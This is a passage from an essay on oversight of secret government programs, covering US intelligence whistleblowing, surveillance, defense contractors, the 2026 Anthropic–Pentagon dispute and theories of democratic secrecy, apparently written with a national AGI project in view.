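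A 1998 law lets employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies report an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. Urgent concerns include serious problems, violations of law and false statements to Congress, but not differences of opinion about policy. An engineer who thought that managers had faked a safety test would probably qualify, but one who thought that nobody should be building the system would not.

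In August 2019 a whistleblower filed a complaint about President Trump's call with the president of Ukraine. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, found the complaint credible. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it after the Justice Department advised that it was not an "urgent concern". The congressional intelligence committees got it about six weeks after it was filed, because Atkinson had told them it existed. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020. Oversight worked in this case, but it depended on an official willing to risk his job.

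Courts provide even less oversight. In *United States v. Richardson*, taxpayer William Richardson argued that secret CIA spending violated the Constitution's requirement of a public account. In June 1974 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that he could not sue, because he had suffered no harm different from that of taxpayers in general. It therefore did not decide whether the secrecy was constitutional. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that perhaps nobody could bring such a case, and thought this supported leaving the matter to Congress and the voters. That answer is unsatisfying when voters and most members of Congress do not know about the program.

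### The satellite agency's money

The National Reconnaissance Office builds and operates American spy satellites. It was founded in 1961, and the government did not admit that it existed until 1992. By then the intelligence committees had been authorizing its budget for about 15 years.

In August 1994 the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee announced that the National Reconnaissance Office was building a headquarters near Washington's Dulles airport for more than $300 million, and said they had not known the full cost. The office replied that the money had been in its budget papers, but it had not presented the building there as one large project. A review by the Defense Department and the CIA found no intent to mislead Congress, though it criticized how the office had presented the costs. British officials had presented the costs of Chevaline, an upgrade to the Polaris nuclear missile,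 in much the same way.

The next year it emerged that the office had also accumulated more than $1 billion in unspent money, and estimates later rose to almost $4 billion. The office had requested money for satellites well before it needed to and kept the balances in separate accounts for separate secret programs, so few people could see the total. In February 1996 the defense secretary and the head of the CIA dismissed the office's director and his deputy.

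The case gives some support to both sides. Overseers did find the problems, and senior officials lost their jobs. But the committees had a clear legal right to the figures and had funded the agency for years. They still missed a very large building, and an unusual AI model would be much easier to miss.

The Senate intelligence committee knew enough about a later satellite program to object to it, but could not end it. In December 2004 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's senior Democrat, said on the Senate floor that an unnamed secret program was wasteful and dangerous to national security. The committee had voted two years running to end the program, but the appropriations committees kept funding it. The Washington Post identified it as a stealth satellite that might cost $9.5 billion. The director of national intelligence reportedly canceled it in 2007. The intelligence committees can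 authorize spending, but the appropriations committees supply the money, and they have many other responsibilities.

### Warrantless surveillance after 2001

In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without the court orders that a 1978 law required. The NSA also collected records of calls and emails in bulk. The administration at first briefed only the four leaders of the intelligence committees.

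Rockefeller attended a briefing on July 17, 2003, and wrote a letter to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand that day. He explained that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult his own staff or lawyers, so he felt unable to evaluate the program fully, let alone endorse it. The program continued after his letter, and he kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms.

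When Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, the committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, accused him of "feigning helplessness". Roberts had a point, because a senator could have asked for a wider briefing, threatened the NSA's budget or objected repeatedly. Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA, told five inspectors general that no member had ever suggested in a briefing that he stop the program, according to their joint 2009 report. But a person who doubts his own understanding is unlikely to demand that officials stop something they call essential to preventing another terrorist attack, though advice from even one independent lawyer might have changed that.

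Lawyers inside the executive branch did change the program. In early 2004 the Justice Department concluded that part of it had no adequate legal basis. The administration summoned the Gang of Eight that March, and the participants later disagreed about whether the legislators had endorsed continuing it. Bush continued the program without the department's approval and altered it only after James Comey, the deputy attorney general, and Robert Mueller, the FBI director, had prepared to resign. Unlike Rockefeller, Comey had a staff of lawyers who had read the relevant opinions.

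The New York Times revealed the program in December 2005. The inspectors general counted about 49 briefings for members of Congress and their staff between 2001 and early 2007, only 17 of them before the story appeared. In January 2006 the Congressional Research Service advised that limiting notice to the Gang of Eight appeared inconsistent with the law if the program was intelligence collection rather than covert action. In 2007 and 2008 Congress debated new surveillance laws and authorized much of the program by statute. Congress might therefore have agreed to a similar program in 2001 if it had been informed, though probably with conditions.

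### Why so few legislators do this work

The political scientist Amy Zegart argued in her 2011 book *Eyes on Spies* that weak oversight of intelligence results mainly from incentives Congress creates for itself. A member who spends years studying satellites gets little in return, because few interest groups care, voters cannot see the results, and the member cannot talk about successes. Zegart also blamed the division between the committees that authorize programs and those that fund them, and term limits on the intelligence committees. The Senate dropped its eight-year limit in 2004, but the House kept one.

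Her point about term limits complicates efforts to avoid another Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Short terms make members less likely to become advocates for a program, but they also remove members just as they begin to understand the subject. Rotating the members while keeping an expert staff might work better.

McCubbins and Schwartz distinguished "police patrol" oversight, in which legislators look for problems themselves, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which they respond to complaints from others. They thought legislators were sensible to wait for complaints, because outsiders look for problems at their own expense and members can concentrate on the complaints that matter to voters. Secrecy prevents most of these complaints without making it more rewarding for members to look for problems themselves. Hersh's article in 1974 and the Times story in 2005 both worked as alarms, but only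 because people had disclosed secrets, usually at some legal risk.

Defenders of the system reply that oversight often works quietly. Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA, has written that officials would have approved some crazy schemes if they had not expected hard questions from Congress. Time reported in 2004 that Nancy Pelosi, then the House minority leader, objected strongly to a secret plan to help favored candidates in Iraq's coming election, and that the administration scaled it back. If that account is right, Pelosi, as a member of the Gang of Eight, achieved more with a private protest than Rockefeller did with his letter. The plan was also one that any experienced politician could judge without a technical adviser.

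Quiet oversight may work better than its public record suggests, because outsiders cannot count the schemes it deterred officials from proposing. But secrecy also hides its failures. In the Senate committee's investigation of the CIA's treatment of prisoners, expert staff read more than six million pages and concluded that the CIA had repeatedly misled Congress. However, the investigation began in 2009, after the CIA had stopped the practices it examined, and the committee did not publish its summary until December 2014.

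Britain created a permanent intelligence oversight committee later than Congress did and gave it less power. A 1994 law established the Intelligence and Security Committee, and a 2013 law formally made it a committee of Parliament. The prime minister nominates its nine members, and Parliament appoints them. Ministers can withhold some information from the committee, and the prime minister can require it to remove passages from its reports. It does not authorize the agencies' budgets. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Prime Minister Boris Johnson in October 2019 but could not publish it until July 2020, after a general election and a long delay in appointing new members. In its report for 2022–2023, the committee complained that it had not met a prime minister since December 2014.

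## Private contractors in classified programs, from Hanford to the AI companies

Congressional committees oversee government agencies, but companies do much of the work in American classified programs. In 2010 The Washington Post estimated that 265,000 of the 854,000 people with top-secret clearances were contractors. A national AGI project would probably rely on companies even more, because they employ most of the people who know how to train a frontier model.

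### Three ways to hire a company

At Hanford the government owned the plant and a company ran it. In late 1942 Groves persuaded the chemical company DuPont to design, build and operate the reactors that made plutonium. Critics had accused DuPont of profiteering in the First World War, so it took a fee of one dollar and gave up any patents. It also insisted that the government cover its losses.

DuPont's engineers gave the first large reactor 2,004 fuel tubes, although the physicists had asked for 1,500. When reactor poisoning shut it down in September 1944, the operators solved the problem by loading fuel into the spare tubes. Few people in the government could have judged beforehand whether the extra tubes were a sensible precaution or a waste of money.

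General Electric took over Hanford in 1946. In December 1949 its operators deliberately released a large amount of radioactive iodine, apparently to help the Air Force learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants. People who lived downwind found out in 1986, when the Energy Department published about 19,000 pages of Hanford's records.

Rocky Flats, near Denver, worked the same way. Dow Chemical and later Rockwell made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons in a government-owned plant. The FBI raided the plant in June 1989. Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million, but maintained that the Energy Department had known what the company was doing. Several grand jurors later said they had wanted to charge individual managers and officials too, but prosecutors charged only the company.

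The government also sponsors federally funded research and development centers, which universities, nonprofits or companies run under long-term agreements. Los Alamos is one. Federal rules let a center see government and commercial secrets that ordinary contractors cannot, and in return it must avoid conflicts of interest and may not compete with private firms. Such a center could be a good place to test an AGI system, since it would have no rival product to sell. But it would depend on its sponsor for money, and the sponsor might be the agency building the system.

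Finally, an agency can sign a classified contract with a firm that owns the technology. The Pentagon gets frontier models through such contracts, which give the government the least control. At Hanford, the government could replace DuPont with General Electric because it owned the reactors. But when it buys access to a company's model, the company normally keeps the weights and the knowledge of how to train the next version. The Pentagon published a guide to acquiring intellectual property in military AI in August 2025. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the Pentagon's strategy was conflicted, and that a dispute with a major supplier exposed this within months.

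### Where contracting weakens accountability

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but it exempts classified material, trade secrets and confidential business information. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that companies no longer have to show that disclosure would cause them substantial competitive harm for the business exemption to apply. Records that stay in a company's files may fall outside the act. The results of an AGI contractor's safety tests could therefore remain private even after the government had declassified the project.

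Contractors may also avoid paying for their mistakes. Since the late 1950s, federal laws have allowed the government to indemnify companies against nuclear accidents and other unusually hazardous risks, promising to pay if they are held liable. Without that promise, few firms would accept dangerous work that no insurer would cover, but it also gives them less reason to be careful. Neighbors of Rocky Flats sued Dow and Rockwell in 1990 over plutonium contamination, and the companies settled in 2016 for $375 million. The Energy Department had indemnified both companies, so taxpayers paid the settlement. They had known little about the plant when they took on the risk.

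A federal function is "inherently governmental" if it is so closely tied to the public interest that only public officials should perform it, such as commanding troops or setting an agency's policy. Contractors may still advise officials and draft documents for them, so an official can end up approving decisions that a company has effectively made. AI makes it harder to tell which work is inherently governmental. A company that trains a model to refuse certain orders, or to give a certain weight to civilian deaths, makes choices that would count as policy if an official wrote them down.

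Officials who lack technical staff also have trouble telling whether a contractor's claims are right. They may have to rely on the contractor's own answers, or hire people who recently worked for it and may hope to return.

Contractors' employees might report a problem, but Congress did not extend protection from retaliation to them until January 2018, after a 2014 law had given similar protection to intelligence agency employees who reported wrongdoing through approved channels. Complaints go to inspectors general and agency heads, and a worker who loses generally cannot take the case to a jury. The broader law for defense contractors' employees excludes intelligence work. An agency can also ask a company to take someone off a contract, and it may be hard to prove why.

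### The A-12: a failure that no court could assign

In 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the A-12, a carrier-based stealth attack aircraft, for a fixed price of $4.8 billion. The A-12 was a special access program, so fewer cost analysts and auditors had access to it than to an ordinary aircraft program.

In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the program was in reasonable shape, apparently unaware that it was not. About five weeks later the companies told the Navy that they would miss the schedule and exceed the price. A Navy inquiry found that the project's cost reports had already pointed to a large overrun, but managers had passed on the optimistic estimates.

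By December the companies were almost two years behind and spending $120 million to $150 million a month, according to the Supreme Court's ruling, which FindLaw reproduces. They offered to absorb a $1.5 billion loss if the Navy would pay their costs from then on. The Navy canceled the contract on January 7, 1991. The companies had spent $3.88 billion, of which the government had paid $2.68 billion, and no aircraft had flown.

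The Navy demanded about $1.35 billion back for work it had never accepted. The companies sued, arguing that the government already knew how to build stealth aircraft from the Air Force's F-117 and B-2 and had wrongly withheld that "superior knowledge." If so, the government was partly at fault for the delays.

To test this argument, the court needed evidence of what the government knew. Ten members of the companies' legal team received access to the two older programs, four of them to the most sensitive parts. In 1993 a former Navy official revealed military secrets in a deposition, and copies of it circulated for a month before security officers noticed. The Air Force then invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The trial judge concluded that any ruling on such partial evidence "would be a sham" and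 stopped the inquiry into superior knowledge.

The Supreme Court established the modern state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilians had died in the crash of a B-29 bomber, and the Air Force refused to give their widows the accident report. The Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little that looked like a military secret. The case is a reason for courts to test claims of secrecy before accepting them, though secrets really had leaked during the A-12 litigation.

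In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a unanimous Supreme Court held that if secrecy prevents a court from judging a contractor's plausible defense, the court should not judge the government's claim against the contractor either. The companies kept the $1.35 billion the government had paid them but could not recover the additional $1.2 billion they had spent. Justice Antonin Scalia called the outcome "rough, very rough, equity". The parties settled in 2014, when the companies agreed to provide about $400 million in aircraft and other credits.

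The ruling was arguably fair to the parties, but the public never got a final judgment on who had wasted its money. Scalia suggested that future contractors could negotiate the timing of payments to allow for this risk. An AGI company with strong bargaining power would presumably ask to be paid early, and the government might then be unable to recover the money in court.

Secrecy was only one cause of the failure. The aircraft was too heavy, the fixed price was unrealistic, and many unclassified weapons have also cost far more than planned. But secrecy reduced the number of people who might have caught the false optimism in 1990, and it later prevented the courts from settling who was to blame.

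### Trailblazer

Around 2000 the NSA began planning Trailblazer, a system for finding useful intelligence in the growing flow of digital communications. In 2002 it gave SAIC a $280 million contract to build a demonstration version. The NSA's deputy director had worked at SAIC before returning to the agency.

A small team inside the NSA had already built a prototype called ThinThread for roughly $3 million. Its designers said it could do much of the work and would encrypt Americans' data until analysts had legal grounds to read it. NSA managers doubted it could handle the volume and chose Trailblazer. In September 2002, Diane Roark, a former aide to the House intelligence committee, and three former NSA employees who had worked on ThinThread complained to the Defense Department's inspector general about waste. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, gave the investigators information.

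The inspector general's report of December 2004 largely supported them. It found that the NSA was developing a less capable system that would take longer and cost significantly more. Michael Hayden, the agency's director, told senators in 2005 that Trailblazer was several hundred million dollars over budget, and the NSA abandoned it the next year. Most estimates put its total cost above $1 billion. The report became public only in 2011, with most of it blacked out.

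Several of the complainants had designed the rejected system and so had an interest in the outcome, but the inspector general, who had none, largely agreed with them. In 2007, during an investigation into the leak of the warrantless surveillance program, the FBI searched the homes of all four complainants and of Drake. Drake had also given a Baltimore Sun reporter information about the NSA that he said was unclassified. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies in 2010, five of them under the Espionage Act. The case collapsed just before trial, and he got a year of probation after pleading guilty to misuse of a government computer, a misdemeanor.

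Drake and the others had used the approved channel, which produced an accurate report. The report did not save the money, and armed agents later entered the homes of people who had taken part. An engineer at an AGI contractor who knew this history might reasonably decide to say nothing.

### Frontier models on classified networks

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the arrangement in unusual detail. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. From March 2025, national security users had their own version, Claude Gov, which they accessed through other contractors' platforms. In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That summer,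 the Pentagon also made deals worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI.

The ceilings on these agreements are public, as is Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 9, 2026 order that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Outsiders generally do not know the full terms, what the agencies do with the models, or how the government's lawyers decide that a use is lawful. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal in late February 2026, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. In a leaked memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". Without the full contract, the public has little basis for deciding whether he was right.

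Anthropic also had little ability to see how the government used its models. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company could not monitor compliance with these limits, because although Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, Anthropic had no access to the scores or the prompts. If an agency had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from the agency, a partner firm or the press.

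### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without its usage limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

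Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it, and in early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the justification, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said he thought they were "very close".

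Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March while the case continued, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no evidence of such a risk. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and Pentagon staff tested each new version before using it. Lin concluded that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. Hegseth had notified congressional committees, as the law required, but his letters did not describe any less drastic measures he had considered. AP's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

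The second law, from 2018, is broader, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review its use. In April that court declined to suspend the designation. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one.

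Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report that quotes the opinion at length, explains the majority's reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, and the majority held that the person needs no bad motive. Anthropic had no hidden switch, but it shaped Claude's behavior each time it trained a new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. Unlike Lin, the judges thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

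Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the verbs around it in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion. A contractor that openly enforces restrictions in its own contract does not fit that description. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

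Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

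Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that, in the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. Other agencies may use it. The government has acted inconsistently, though. According to news reports Lin cited, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model around April.

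### A check or an unelected veto?

The government's case starts from elections. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces within laws written by Congress, but they did not choose Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote after the April ruling that military control belongs to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. If every supplier could add its own moral conditions, officers might have to keep track of different rules for different weapons.

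A commander could also reasonably want to know in advance that a supplier would not object to an operation. Michael said that Anthropic had suggested in a meeting that the Pentagon could call to ask for an exception to the company's limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026, though Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But her point applies to every frontier model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals.

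Anthropic replies that it never claimed to make military decisions. It declined to sell its product for two purposes and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth himself said he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, so Anthropic's refusal was not a veto. The company also knew better than the Pentagon how often its model made mistakes, and hiding its doubts to keep the contract would hardly have served the public. Retired military officers and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

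Calling a company's refusal a "veto" is an exaggeration in 2026. It would be more accurate if one company were far ahead of its rivals, or if a national project had absorbed them all, because a single refusal could then stop the government from doing something lawful that voters wanted. The government would also have a better argument for compelling cooperation.

Anthropic's refusal was also a weak check. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and its only power was to withhold it. It also answers to its owners and could change its mind for money. Its refusal was most useful for alerting Congress and the public. Because the company objected publicly and then sued, they learned about contract terms, internal emails and a disagreement over domestic surveillance that would otherwise have stayed private. Companies will object publicly less often if the September ruling stands.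 Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a threat.

Congress could prohibit AI-driven mass surveillance of Americans or authorize it with conditions. Either law would bind every supplier and every administration.

### Could the government classify private research?

A company that joins a national project accepts secrecy by contract, and courts enforce the nondisclosure agreements its employees sign. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he published without the required review, even though the government did not claim the book contained classified information.

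It is much harder to impose secrecy on a company that has not agreed to it. Executive Order 13526 does not cover work a company does for itself, and it bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. A president who wanted to classify a private laboratory's training methods would therefore probably need a new law.

Two existing laws show how the government might impose secrecy on private AI research. One is the Atomic Energy Act, with its "born secret" rule. The other, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, lets the government forbid an inventor to publish or patent an invention, even if no public money paid for it. Several thousand secrecy orders are in force under this act at any time, most of them on inventions the government had some part in. Officials sometimes withdraw an order when the inventor objects publicly. In 1978, for example,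 the government put a secrecy order on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and lifted the order within months.

A law that stopped researchers from publishing would face a First Amendment challenge. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) calls such a law a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume that these bans are unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government has to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. It failed to do so in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

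In 1979, a judge temporarily barred the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the article's author had used unclassified sources. The government dropped the case about six months later, after similar information appeared elsewhere. No higher court decided whether the secrecy rule in the Atomic Energy Act was constitutional, so the case is a weak precedent for AI.

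How much First Amendment protection AI research gets would depend on what the government tried to suppress. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects algorithms but not model weights. They rely partly on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who challenged export rules that required a license to publish his encryption software. In the 1990s courts agreed with him about source code, which people can read, but an appeals court distinguished it from compiled code, which only machines run. The appeals court's ruling is not binding. Weights look more like compiled code, since nobody can read them to learn an idea. Academic papers would have the strongest protection, and a company's commercial research might have somewhat less.

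The government could probably bar a company from releasing the weights of a dangerous model. It would have much more trouble suppressing a paper about a better training method, because the harm would depend on someone else spending a lot of time and computing power to use it. A court might still let the government suppress a detailed recipe for a weapon.

The leading companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so a government may rarely need to force them to. If it wants control over that secrecy, a contract is the easiest way to get it, because contracts avoid most of the First Amendment problem and do not require Congress to vote on a new secrecy law.

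## 1985–2014: theories of when a democracy may keep secrets

A secrecy contract with an AI company may be lawful even if citizens have not in any sense agreed to the secrecy. Political theorists argued about this kind of problem long before the AGI proposals of 2024, usually with nuclear weapons or spying in mind.

To compare their answers, suppose a government is building a nuclear missile that can get past every existing defense. In one version, the "announced missile", the legislature has voted for the weapon by name and everyone can read its purpose and cost, but the design is secret. In the other, the "hidden missile", the same weapon is funded under a vague budget heading and only a few dozen officials know it exists.

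### Leaving it to experts

A very old argument for letting a few people decide in private is that they know more. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this "guardianship" and traced it to Plato, who wanted philosophers to rule. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture taken from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl (1985) treated the bomb as the best case for guardianship. He had long doubted that democracy could cope with the subject, writing in 1953 that its political processes "do not operate effectively" on atomic energy policy, according to Arms Control Wonk (2016).

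Guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and the will to put the public good before their own. Dahl saw no reason to think that nuclear planners had special moral ability, and suspected their work might weaken it. He imagined a choice between two strategies that no expert could settle by calculation. One offers a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war forever, but if war came, it would kill nearly every American. The other makes war more likely, but the war would kill perhaps a quarter of Americans.

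He also doubted the experts' technical judgment. When the United States decided to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, many critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. By 1985 the decision was widely regarded as a mistake. As late as 1982, the warning center of the North American air defense command had no reliable emergency power supply.

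These examples don't prove that openness produces better decisions, since the critics of multiple warheads knew about the plan and still lost the argument. Experts can also raise the moral objection themselves, as the government's scientific advisers did in 1949 when the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted the hydrogen bomb. But Dahl claimed only that experts' knowledge gives them no right to rule, not that they are always wrong.

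He distinguished guardianship from delegation. Under guardianship, people give up authority permanently and can recover it only by revolution. American nuclear officials held delegated authority, subject to some real political control. The announced missile is under this kind of control because a legislature that dislikes it can cancel it. The officials behind the hidden missile also formally hold delegated authority, but most legislators do not know the missile exists and so cannot try to take that authority back.

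### Agreeing to the rules in advance

Dennis Thompson's *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) starts from the fact that some policies work only if they stay secret. Citizens cannot approve such a policy directly, because telling them about it would ruin it. According to Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010), Thompson compared this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics.

Thompson's solution was to make the rules about secrecy public. Citizens can openly debate what kinds of information officials may withhold, and officials can then keep particular secrets under those rules. For example, Americans expect their government to spy on foreign terrorists and to hide the names of its agents. The executive order on classification is one such public rule, though a president issued it without a vote in Congress.

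This works for the announced missile, because the public can accept a rule that weapon designs stay secret and can see that the rule applies to this weapon. A defender of the hidden missile would have to rely on a weaker suggestion of Thompson's, quoted in *People's right to know and state secrecy*, that citizens might well "consent if they had the opportunity" to policies that publicity would undermine. But officials who keep a program's existence secret have little basis for guessing what the public would accept because, as Pozen points out, any serious attempt to find out would reveal part of the secret.

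Some philosophers think that this debate favors transparency too much from the start. Mokrosinska (2018) observes that most defenses of secrecy treat it as an exception to democratic principles. An alternative is to treat secret decisions as an ordinary use of democratic authority. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* draws on the idea that authority is "content-independent", meaning roughly that a law binds people because of who made it, whether or not they agree with what it says. One could argue that citizens therefore need not know the content of every decision. Even so, the argument supports the announced missile more strongly, because the legislature that approved it had the authority to do so and knew it was making a decision.

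### Deep and shallow secrets

The legal scholar David Pozen would call the design of the announced missile a shallow secret, because outsiders know that the government is withholding it, and the hidden missile a deep secret, because they do not suspect that it exists. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced these terms in 1988 for disputes between private parties. For example, what a boss said in a meeting about an employee's work is a shallow secret if she knows that the meeting happened, and a deep secret if she has no idea that it did.

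In a government, some officials usually know what others do not, so Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree. A secret's depth depends on how many people know of it, what kinds of people they are, how much they know, and when they find out. In his example, the CIA plans to kill a foreign prime minister. Telling a few Justice Department lawyers would make the secret less deep even if the public heard nothing, because the lawyers' job is to enforce the law and they would probably object. Telling the public the day after the killing would come too late to make much difference.

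Depth matters for accountability because people can respond to a secret only if they know there is one. Opponents of the announced missile cannot see its design, but they can question the cost, estimate the range, or vote against the politicians who support it. An engineer who has worked on a similar design can offer to help. None of this can happen with the hidden missile, so the public must rely on the good faith of the officials in charge. Pozen doubts that people can rationally consent in advance to secrets this deep, and he compares such consent to voting to give up the right to vote.

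He also argues that some of the usual reasons for secrecy justify only shallow secrets. One such reason is that advisers speak more freely in private. The British government made a similar argument when it refused to release minutes of Cabinet discussions about military action in Iraq, according to Universiteit Leiden's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026). The contents were secret, but everyone knew the Cabinet had discussed the subject. US Supreme Court justices likewise discuss cases in private, at conferences that everyone knows about.

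Pozen accepts that deep secrecy sometimes has practical advantages, because a vague hint can spoil a surprise and an adversary can work out a plan from several harmless facts. He thinks these advantages might occasionally make a deep secret the lesser evil, but that the secret would still lack a democratic justification. He also concedes that his view would be very hard to test, since researchers can study only the deep secrets that have come to light.

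A more practical difficulty is deciding how broadly to describe the secret. During the Second World War, the public expected the government to develop new weapons, but hardly anyone expected an atomic one. The bomb was therefore a deep secret if described as a nuclear weapon, but a shallow one if described only as a new weapon. An official could make almost any secret seem shallow by describing it broadly enough. Pozen has no complete answer, but he suggests asking whether people had fair notice. Wartime Americans knew that the government would keep military secrets, but they had no reason to expect that it would conduct radiation experiments on people.

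His remedies include disclosing secret activities in general terms and letting other agencies and branches of government review them. The National Security Archive's *What is deep secrecy* (2010) called his emphasis on the space between full publicity and total secrecy "very troubling" for advocates of freedom of information. The archive works to get government records released, and a general description of a program is a poor substitute for them.

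### Who checks the people who keep secrets

Even when outsiders know a secret exists, someone has to judge whether the government should keep it. The political scientist Rahul Sagar encountered this problem as a student researching India's nuclear tests. A senior official held up a file and said it contained everything Sagar needed to know, but that he could not share it (Yale-NUS College's *Professor Rahul Sagar talks about his new book Secrets and Leaks*).

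In *Secrets and Leaks*, Sagar (2013) finds a problem with each group that might regulate state secrecy. Judges and lawmakers lack the relevant information and cannot tell how much harm disclosure would do, so judges tend to defer to the executive, as the Supreme Court did over the Air Force's accident report. Congress also faces executive privilege, the president's claimed right to withhold information. Whistleblowers can expect retaliation, as happened to the people who complained about the NSA's Trailblazer program.

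Officials who fear retaliation often leak anonymously instead. Sagar thinks the public has to tolerate leaks because they are the only credible check on the executive, according to a summary of his book on the bookseller Powell's website. But when a source is anonymous, readers have trouble telling whether the aim is to expose wrongdoing or to help a political faction. He therefore wants the public to treat leaks skeptically and to criticize irresponsible journalism.

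The opinion article *Democracy can’t function without secrecy* (Hot Air, 2017) is less tolerant of leaks. It argues that because officials answer to voters, people who reveal national secrets claim a right to override democratic decisions. This is a good objection to leaking the design of the announced missile, which the legislature chose to build knowing that the design would be secret. It is a much weaker objection to revealing that the hidden missile exists, because there was no informed vote to override.

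Sagar probably goes too far in calling leaks the only credible check. Justice Department lawyers forced changes to the NSA's warrantless surveillance program in 2004, more than a year before The New York Times revealed it. Pozen thinks deep secrecy may itself encourage leaks, because objectors have so few colleagues to persuade. He suggests this explains why Thomas Tamm, another Justice Department lawyer, called the Times about the program. If so, letting more officials object in private might protect a secret better than excluding them.

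### Consent to using a weapon

In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Harvard professor Elaine Scarry argues that nuclear weapons have removed war from citizens' consent. She thinks they are closer to torture, which involves no consent from the person who suffers it, than to conventional war, which allows many levels of consent (Geographical Imaginations' *Scarry thoughts* (2014)). On her view, the announced missile would be almost as objectionable as the hidden one.

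Part of her argument is constitutional. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and she reads the Second Amendment's right to bear arms as distributing weapons across the whole population. A weapon that lets one person kill millions defeats both provisions, according to Publishers Weekly's summary of *Thermonuclear Monarchy*.

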